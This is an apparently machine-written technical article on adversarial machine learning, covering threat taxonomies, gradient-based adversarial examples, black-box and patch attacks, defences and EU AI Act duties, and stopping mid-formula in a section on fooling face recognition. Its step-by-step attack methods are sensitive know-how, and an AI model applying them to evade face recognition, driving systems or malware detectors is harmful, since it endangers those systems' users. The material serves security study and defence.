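# Adversarial examples, data poisoning and privacy extraction in deep learning, and how they differ from backdoors

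## How a deep learning model is built and used, and where an attacker can reach it

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit the way a machine-learning system learns from data, and defences against them. A deep learning system runs on millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure sets by working through a large collection of examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer. Nobody can simply read those numbers to find out how the system will treat a new input. An attacker can exploit this by altering the input the system receives (adversarial examples), altering the training examples (data poisoning), extracting private information from the system's answers (privacy extraction), or planting hidden behaviour that a secret signal switches on (backdoors).

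In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It reports more than 11,354 papers on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. It also notes that cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions, whereas no comparable information-theoretic proof exists for widely used learning algorithms. Developers therefore mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can undo them.

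### A function with adjustable numbers

A deep network is a mathematical function, F(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The symbol θ stands for the parameters, also called weights. The function consists of layers, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The results then go to the next layer.

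In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each possible answer. A formula called the softmax turns these scores z into shares that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If a road-sign classifier gives a score of 4 to "stop", 2 to "speed limit" and 1 to "give way", the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the program reports a stop sign. A network can give 99% to a wrong answer, so it is safer to treat the shares as scores than as probabilities.

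Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the share that the network gave to the correct answer. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the sign is a stop sign and 3.17 if it is a give-way sign. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss over a batch of examples, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, and η is the step size. Training repeats this update over many batches.

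Many of the attacks described below arise from this training procedure. The calculus used to find how the loss changes with each weight can also find how it changes with each pixel, so an attacker can use it to choose which pixels to change slightly. Anyone who supplies training examples has some influence over the final weights. Because training lowers the loss on particular records, the trained model often fits those records better than similar records it was not trained on, which can leave traces of them in its answers.

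### From collected data to a running system

Building a model starts with collecting data, much of it from strangers. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. Anyone whose page met that threshold could get text into the training data. Next, staff, paid crowdworkers or software label each item with the right answer. In malware detection, the labels often come from existing anti-virus products, so someone who submits a file controls its contents but does not directly control its label.

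Developers can train a model themselves, or they can send the data and the network design to a cloud provider, who then controls the whole training phase. Many don't train from scratch but fine-tune a pretrained model that someone else has published, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their own. This saves data and computing power but requires trusting a stranger's weights. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a popular clean model, retrains it on crafted data and uploads the result to a model market. An attacker can also get in through the software, since the common training frameworks depend on third-party packages that few users audit. In federated learning, many participants train on their own devices and a server combines their updates, so every participant can influence the shared model.

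Before release, the developer tests the model on examples held back from training and measures its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. This test reveals very little about how the model behaves on other inputs. Gao and colleagues identify possible backdoor attacks at every stage of the pipeline except this one, because a backdoor has to stay inactive during the test to avoid detection.

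Deployment puts the model into service, behind a web interface, on a phone or in a car, where it receives inputs from the outside world and returns answers. As conditions change, developers collect new data, often from the system's own operation, and train again, which reopens the earlier stages to anyone who can influence that data. Vassilev and colleagues cite systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants, which operators retrain on live sensor readings because the normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can cause the detector to miss the real attack later.

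A model can also go wrong at any of these points without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in a model's output, and either kind may affect the model, its inputs or its training data. For example, a detector trained only on summer roads may fail in snow.

### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

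Besides the stage of the attack, the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker who wants the model to give wrong answers, for example so that a face recognition gate opens for the wrong person, commits an integrity violation. An attacker who wants to make the system useless attacks its availability, and can do so by poisoning the training data or just by sending queries. In an energy-latency attack, for example, the attacker sends inputs that force the model to use as much time and power as possible. An attacker who wants restricted information commits a privacy compromise.

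Vassilev and colleagues count theft of the model itself as a privacy attack. Traditional computer security would call this a breach of confidentiality, but researchers in this field have tended to use "privacy" for leaks of either training data or a model's weights or design. Copying a malware detector is therefore a privacy attack even if it exposes nobody's personal data. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse as an attacker goal, which means getting around the developer's restrictions on the model.

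The taxonomy lists six capabilities:

- training data control: inserting or changing some of the training items;
- model control: changing the parameters, for instance through malicious updates in federated learning;
- testing data control: changing the inputs that the deployed model receives;
- label limit, which is really a restriction: the attacker can change training items but not their labels;
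- source code control: changing the learning algorithm or a library it uses;
- query access: sending inputs and reading the answers.

The term "testing data" can confuse readers who compare technical and legal texts. In the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), testing data are used to evaluate a system before it goes on the market, and "input data" are what a running system receives.

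A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the network's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do to a commercial service. An outsider can also build a surrogate model, attack it with white-box methods, and try the result on the real target.

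### Face recognition, driving and malware detection

A face recognition program finds the face in a picture, crops and aligns it, and passes it through a network that returns a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them. Developers train the network to give similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. When a person enrols, the system stores their list. It later computes a list from a new picture and reports a match if the two lists are similar enough to pass a threshold. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more rightful users. Some systems perform verification, which compares a person with their own stored data, as when a phone unlocks. Others perform identification, which searches a database to find out who the person is. New people can enrol without any retraining, so a flaw in the network affects people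 whose pictures were not used to train it.

A driving system takes in camera images and, in many vehicles, readings from LiDAR, a sensor that times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. A detection network uses this data to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and signs, and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Tracking software links the boxes over time, and a planner chooses a path and speed, which the controls carry out by steering and braking. Some newer designs merge several of these steps into one large network. Where the steps are separate, a detection error affects the car's driving only if it carries through the later steps, so missing a stop sign in a single frame may change nothing. An attacker can alter the network's input without touching the car, for example by putting a sticker on a sign.

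A malware detector scores how likely a file is to be malicious, and the security software blocks files that score above a threshold. Some detectors use features such as the system functions a program calls, the sizes of its sections and the text strings inside it, while others pass the raw bytes to the network. Both error rates have to be very low, because a false alarm on a common program can disable many machines and a miss lets an intruder in. Malware authors routinely produce files that the detector scans, and those files end up in the collections that vendors use to train the next version. Attackers therefore have more regular access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs than they do with any other system in this group.

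### Where each threat falls

| Threat | Definition | Where the attacker acts |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An input that an attacker has altered so that a trained, unmodified model gives a wrong answer | Deployment |
| Data poisoning | Adding or changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants | Data collection, labelling, updating |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model and that appears only when a trigger, such as a pattern, object or phrase, is present | Planting at any stage except testing; the trigger at deployment |
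| Privacy extraction | Learning about a model's training data, or about the model itself, from its outputs, updates or weights | Mostly deployment; also training, where participants exchange updates |

Researchers disagree about how much the word "poisoning" covers. Gao and colleagues reserve it, by convention, for attacks that lower a model's accuracy in general, and treat backdoors separately. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to any attack at the training stage, including backdoor poisoning. The wider usage is more practical because it describes a method, and attackers can use the same method for different goals. Even under this usage, not every backdoor is a case of data poisoning, because an attacker can create one by editing a model's weights without poisoning any data.

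### The duty in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes much of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses Article 15 of the Act, where paragraph 4 covers errors and faults and paragraph 5 covers attacks. According to the European Commission's text, *Article 15*, paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must, "where appropriate", take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components), adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

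The paragraph therefore names adversarial examples and data poisoning. It covers privacy extraction under "confidentiality attacks", which it does not define, though *Recital 76* of the Act gives membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a given record was in the training data, as an example of an attack on a trained model. The paragraph does not use the word "backdoor". A backdoor introduced through training data or a pretrained component would fall under one of the poisoning headings. One planted by a hired training provider fits less well, since such a provider is arguably not an unauthorised third party. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard, repeats the Act's list and offers criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough.

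The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Act containing Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

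The Act does not cover the three test systems equally. Annex III covers remote identification by face but not verification that only confirms a person's claimed identity, and it has no entry for malware detectors. Section B of Annex I lists the laws on car approval, and the amended Article 2(2) exempts products under that section from most of the Act, including Article 15, so any equivalent duty for driving systems has to come from vehicle law.

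## Adversarial examples: inputs altered to make a trained model err

An attacker makes an adversarial example by changing only the input to a trained model. Researchers call this change the perturbation. Anyone who can supply inputs to a running system can try this attack. Most of the research uses image classifiers, partly because images are easy to change by small amounts and a person can check whether an altered image still shows the same thing.

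### The formal definition

Take an input x with correct label y, a model with weights θ, and the loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the model gives the correct label a low share. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, and the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the limit on that size. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, and so minimises L(θ, x + δ, t) under the same limit. In both cases x + δ must remain a valid input, so if an image's pixel values run from 0 to 1, every altered value must stay in that range. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, rate targeted attacks as harder, especially when the target class is far from the original one.

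Researchers usually measure a perturbation's size with one of three norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, and the L0 norm is the number of values that differ. For small colour photographs, a common limit is an L∞ norm of 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right when an attacker may use any perturbation within the limit. Nobody can test every perturbation, so published figures give the accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has run, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

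### Two papers from 2013

Attacks on spam filters and other simple classifiers are older than deep learning's success with images. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017) introduced the general gradient-based method. Earlier attacks had covered only linear classifiers and a few related types. Biggio and colleagues assumed a detector that computes a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker lowers g(x) by gradient descent while staying within a distance d_max of the original file. They advised going well past the boundary, because a defender could slightly adjust the threshold and catch a file that had only just crossed it.

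They also found that gradient descent can move into regions with no training examples, where the score means very little. They therefore added a "mimicry" term that draws the altered file towards known legitimate ones. This makes evasion more likely to succeed but may require more changes to the file.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r, in the L2 norm, that would make an image classifier f output a chosen label l, so that f(x + r) = l. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, adjusting the weighting until they found a small r that worked. They made the AlexNet image classifier label several photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion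 of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps.

Random changes this small do little. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with about one-sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced its accuracy to zero.

### One step along the gradient

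The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaces the slow search with a single step. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient ∇ₓL, which has one number for each pixel value. A positive number means that raising that value would raise the loss. The attacker then keeps only the signs and sets

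δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign of the gradient is enough if the loss is approximated as linear near x, so that L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ. The change to each pixel value then contributes separately to the total. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the attacker therefore gains most by changing every value by ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. In a targeted attack, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss for the target label t and subtracts the step.

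A linear score shows how much this adds up to. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, and that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If the attacker changes each value by 2/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, all the contributions add together and the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel. The typical movement then grows only with the square root of the number of values, and is √150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03, about 388 times smaller, although each value changes by the same amount. In the road-sign classifier of the previous section, adding 11.8 to the score for "give way" would raise its share from 4% to over 99.9%.

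A real network is not linear and its weights differ in size, so the example shows only how the mechanism works. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it also works on real networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a network that made very few errors on clean digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They justified this large ε by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank and that people can still read the altered digits. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

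### Projected gradient descent

A single step relies on the loss being roughly straight over the whole permitted range. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attacker starts at a random point within the limit and repeats

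xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ limit this is just clipping. If ε is 8 brightness steps and a pixel began at 100, the attack may take it anywhere from 92 to 108, and a step that reaches 109 goes back to 108. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2, which could carry a pixel value by 14 without the clipping.

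The loss has many local maxima, so an attack might stop at a low one and make the network look safer than it is. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart, but their loss values were nearly the same. They therefore conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher ones. Later evidence mostly supports this conjecture. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against a twenty-step attack, and a stronger set of attacks later lowered the published model's accuracy to 44.04%.

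### Attacks without access to the weights

An attacker who cannot compute the target model's gradients can estimate them or use another model's gradients instead. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, a 2021 review of attack techniques, divides black-box attacks by the output the system returns to the attacker.

If the system returns scores, the attacker can pick a random direction u, submit x + hu and x − hu for a small h, and divide the difference in loss by 2h to get the slope along u. Averaging over many directions gives an approximate gradient, which the attacker can use in projected gradient descent as before. Measuring the slope for each of 150,528 pixel values separately would take over 300,000 queries per step, so attackers settle for a rough estimate from far fewer directions.

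If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already has the wrong label, such as a picture of something else, and use binary search between it and the original to find a point on the decision boundary, where the label is about to change. The attacker then queries small random changes to that point to work out which way the boundary faces, and moves along it to a point nearer the original. Withholding the scores therefore means the attack needs more queries, but does not prevent it.

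A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model and uses them against the target, which requires few or no queries to the target. Biggio and colleagues recommended labelling the surrogate's training data with the target's outputs, where these are available, so that the surrogate reproduces the target's mistakes too. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field's first ten years, points out that a surrogate also helps against models with no usable gradient, such as decision trees.

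Adversarial examples vary widely in how well they transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues computed the smallest changes that would fool one digit-recognition network, then tested the altered images on another. Examples made for a larger network caused 20.3% errors on a smaller one, while those made for the smaller network caused 6.6% on the larger. Random noise of greater size caused no errors on either. The changes were barely big enough to fool the network they were made for, so these rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Mądry and colleagues found that their defended CIFAR-10 network kept 64.2% accuracy against examples from an independently trained copy of itself, compared with 50.0% when the same attack had full access to the network. Against examples from an ordinarily trained network it kept 86.0%, almost its accuracy on unaltered images. A developer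 who tests a defence only with transferred examples can therefore badly overrate it.

### One perturbation for many inputs

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation causes errors on many inputs, so the attacker can prepare it in advance and reuse it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a collection of images. Whenever the model still gives an image plus v its original label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that pushes it over the boundary, adds this change to v, and projects v back within the limit. It repeats the pass until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images. An attacker can also find v by running gradient ascent on the average loss over a batch of images, with the same v added to each.

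In a patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels inside a small area by any amount but must leave all the others alone. A printed patch also has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, so attackers average the loss over random transformations while they optimise it, which is called expectation over transformation. Typical settings in the survey by Wang and colleagues are rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original. Attackers use the same approach for worn patterns, such as adversarial glasses, and for stickers on road signs. From the outside, a universal patch looks much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody has tampered with the model.

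### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues found that when they moved an image steadily in the direction of the gradient's sign, the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches. They therefore disagreed with Szegedy and colleagues, who had first pictured adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would almost never hit. They also rejected the idea that combining networks would average out their individual quirks, since a combination of twelve networks still got 91.1% of adversarial digits wrong.

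Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks make these errors because they are too linear. The calculation above requires only a weighted sum of many inputs. The fast gradient sign method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier for telling threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks consist largely of parts that behave linearly, because these are easier to train. Linearity would also explain transfer, if different networks learn roughly the same weights from similar data. As evidence, they reported that when a deep network and a linear model both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a strongly non-linear model.

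The main objection is that the network may not be close to linear between the original image and the altered one. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an exact method for finding those regions along a line. In its experiments, the line from the original image to its adversarial version crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation, but that seems too strong. The slope can change only a little at each boundary, and the argument depends on the total change. Still, the linear approximation clearly fails for larger perturbations. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on single-step examples with a large ε and found no resistance to the multi-step attack, which could not happen if one step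 already found the worst case.

Ilyas and colleagues offered a different account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation. An ordinary network learns any useful feature, including faint patterns that people don't notice and an attacker can easily reverse. To test this, they altered each training image so that an existing network would assign it a different class, such as "cat" for a dog, and relabelled the image with that class. Nearly the whole set then looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained only on this set classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise the new classes. This explains transfer, because separate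 networks trained on similar photographs would pick up the same faint patterns.

The experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations carry useful features, but not that all do. In a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that changed a network's outputs but from which a new network learned nothing about the target class, so at least some adversarial examples are plain errors. The two explanations partly complement each other. Linearity in many dimensions explains how tiny changes add up to a large one, and non-robust features explain why training gives weight to those directions. Neither explanation provides a way to build an accurate network without this vulnerability.

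### Adversarial training

The defence with the best record trains the network on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner problem is to carry out the attack, and the outer one is to train the model as usual on the altered images. For each batch, the developer alters the images by running projected gradient descent against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. With seven attack steps per update, this takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training.

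Training on random noise protects a network far less than training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit network's error on single-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such examples, whereas training on random changes of the same size left the error at 86% or more. Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class. Adversarial training lowered their wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under attack from almost zero to 45.8%.

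Adversarial training protects against the perturbations used in training but doesn't reliably protect against others. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, applies attacks in several norms to ten models trained for the L∞ limit, and reports worst-case failures that the usual single-norm test misses. Robust accuracy also falls as the limit rises. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the robust accuracy of a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 fell from 46.95% at 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

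### Smoothing and verification

Adversarial training offers no proof, but two other approaches do. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put on a firm footing in 2019, wraps a classifier in noise. The system makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the commonest answer. Suppose the top class has probability at least p_A under this noise and every other class at most p_B. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

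R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius R is about 1.16. The guarantee holds for any attack, including ones that nobody has invented. The system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, however, so the certificate carries a small chance of error and may take thousands of runs per image.

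The radius of 1.16 is also small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values, changes each by less than one brightness step. The signed change of 2/255 in the worked example has an L2 norm of 388 × 2/255 ≈ 3.04, which is well outside the radius. More noise can widen the radius, but it also hides detail that the classifier needs.

Formal verification examines the network itself, most simply by tracking the range of values each unit can take. If a unit computes 2a − b, and the permitted perturbations let a vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3, its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, there is no adversarial example within the limit. The ranges tend to widen at each layer because the method ignores how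 the units' values depend on one another, so it often fails to certify safe inputs. Exact methods avoid this by considering separately the cases where each unit is on or off, but the number of cases can double with every unit. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this again reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Why so many defences failed

Many published defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. Rounding the input makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and adding a random step makes the gradient different each time it is computed. In defensive distillation, a developer trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, which pushes the second network's output probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes. An attack that follows such a gradient fails, and the developer may mistake that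 failure for robustness.

An attacker who knows about the defence can work around it. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used new attacks in all three norms and found that defensive distillation added very little robustness. If a defence includes a rounding step, the attacker can run the real system forwards but treat the step as smooth when computing the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker can average many gradients. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied such methods to nine defences from a single conference. They found that seven relied on obstructed gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly.

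RobustBench, a public leaderboard, began in 2020 to try to stop overestimates of this kind. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four white-box and black-box attacks that needs no tuning. One of its early tables included four published defences with clean accuracy of about 89% to 94% and robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%. The organisers exclude defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because they say these often hinder gradient attacks without improving robustness much, unless they come with a proof. A fixed test can still miss weaknesses, so the organisers also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model.

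One such attack displaced the top model on the main CIFAR-10 table. That model used MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaced the operation's gradient with a smooth approximation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of another model without the operation.

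### Robust accuracy today

As of April 2026, the top-ranked network for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench gets 93.68% of clean images right and 73.71% under attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The model dates from 2024, and its developers used 300 million synthetic images to train it. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top-ranked network gets 75.22% of clean images right and 42.66% under attack. For the larger ImageNet photographs, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports raising the L∞ record by 11.4 percentage points, from just under 60% to about 71%, with a very large network and a training set of about a billion images.

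Mid-sized networks score much lower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, a 2026 paper, compares several add-on defences. It lists one, also from 2026, with 84% to 86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% to 50% under AutoAttack, depending on the training method used with it. Much of the improvement in the best results has therefore come from scale and extra data.

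Papers on defences seldom state how accurate the network would have been without them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench tables. It reports by how many percentage points each model's clean accuracy differs from that of the best ordinary model on the same data, and from that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

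| Data and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean gap to best ordinary model | Clean gap to similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

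Comparing models of similar design is a fairer way to measure how much accuracy the defence loses, because the best ordinary models are often bigger and may have had more data. The comparison is still approximate, since about half of the matches are to a related design rather than an identical one. When only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models do better than the average, trailing the best ordinary model by 5.9 points.

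Robustness on CIFAR-10 may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built the leading CIFAR-10 model, measured how robustness grows with network size, data quantity and data quality in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their curves level off near 90%, and getting far beyond the present record would take impractical amounts of computation. They then showed people the attacked images that their best model got wrong, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. In some of these images, the perturbation had changed what the picture appeared to show, so the original label no longer fitted. If the estimate is right, 100% is the wrong target for this test, though the human study was small and the extrapolated curves may not hold for new methods.

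### Does the change have to be small or invisible?

Szegedy and colleagues described the perturbations as imperceptible, and many later definitions keep that condition. It is meant to guarantee that the correct answer hasn't changed. If an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat, the answer "cat" would be correct. A small perturbation norm is a convenient proxy for this requirement because a computer can check it.

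Limiting the size of a change is an imperfect way to ensure that the correct answer stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues found images within the 8/255 limit whose labels no longer fitted. At the extreme, Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Conversely, shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels hardly affects its appearance but can produce a large L2 distance. A bright sticker on a stop sign is plainly visible but doesn't change what the sign means. For malware, the file's appearance is irrelevant, but the altered program must still do its harmful work. A better definition requires the correct answer to stay the same and treats small changes as one way of ensuring that. Invisibility matters to an attacker when a person might be watching.

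An adversarial example is an input altered deliberately to cause an error, so a model's ordinary mistakes don't count. The CIFAR-10 leader has 93.68% clean accuracy, which means it gets about one unaltered photograph in sixteen wrong. Robust accuracy counts these errors too, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. The attack lowers the model's accuracy to 73.71% by causing errors on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. A smudge on the lens that happens to cause an error is also an ordinary fault, even if it changes the pixels in the same way an attacker would.

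The definition also excludes meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit-recognition network, and in 98.35% of cases it assigned a probability above 50% to one of the digits. These inputs had no original image and no correct digit, so the errors are false alarms rather than adversarial examples. A harder case is an attacker who searches ordinary photographs for one that the model already gets wrong and submits it unchanged. The definition excludes this too because the attacker altered nothing, although the system's owner would suffer the same harm. Testing only small perturbations does not show how often such a search would succeed.

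## Adversarial examples against face recognition

People try to fool face recognition systems either to avoid being recognised, which is called dodging, or to be identified as somebody else, usually a chosen person, which is called impersonation. Either attack can use an adversarial example, but the attacker usually has to change what the camera captures because they can't edit the pixels directly.

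### Dodging, impersonation and the threshold

Let f(x) be the list of numbers that the network computes from a picture x, and s the stored list. Most current systems compare the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The system reports a match if cos(f(x), s) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. A dodger has to bring the similarity to their own stored list below τ, while an impersonator has to raise the similarity to the victim's list to at least τ. Impersonation is usually harder because the list computed from the altered face has to be close to one particular stored list, whereas a dodger's only has to be far enough from their own.

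Raising the threshold therefore makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, measured the threshold's effect on ElasticFace, an openly available model. A false match rate (the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts) of 1 in 1,000 required a threshold of about 0.18, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 required about 0.29. On a benchmark that pairs frontal photographs with profiles, the model accepted 97.4% of pairs showing the same person at the lower threshold and 91.7% at the higher one.

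Dodging matters when a system searches a crowd or a photo collection for people who don't want to be found. It does little for an attacker trying to unlock a phone or a door, because failing to match only keeps them out. Impersonation is the main danger for verification. When a system compares a face with everyone enrolled, as at an office entrance, an intruder may not care whom they match.

### What a worn attack adds to the optimisation

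A person wearing an adversarial object controls only a small part of the picture, and the pattern has to survive printing, lighting and the camera. The attacker's problem becomes

minimise over p: average over T of ℓ(f(T(x, p))) + a · S(p) + b · C(p).

Here p is the pattern and T(x, p) is a picture of the wearer with the pattern on, under a random pose, distance and light. For dodging, ℓ is the similarity to the wearer's own record, and for impersonation it is minus the similarity to the victim's. The average over T is the expectation over transformation described in the previous section. S penalises roughness, C penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and a and b are the weights of these penalties.

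Roughness is usually measured by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

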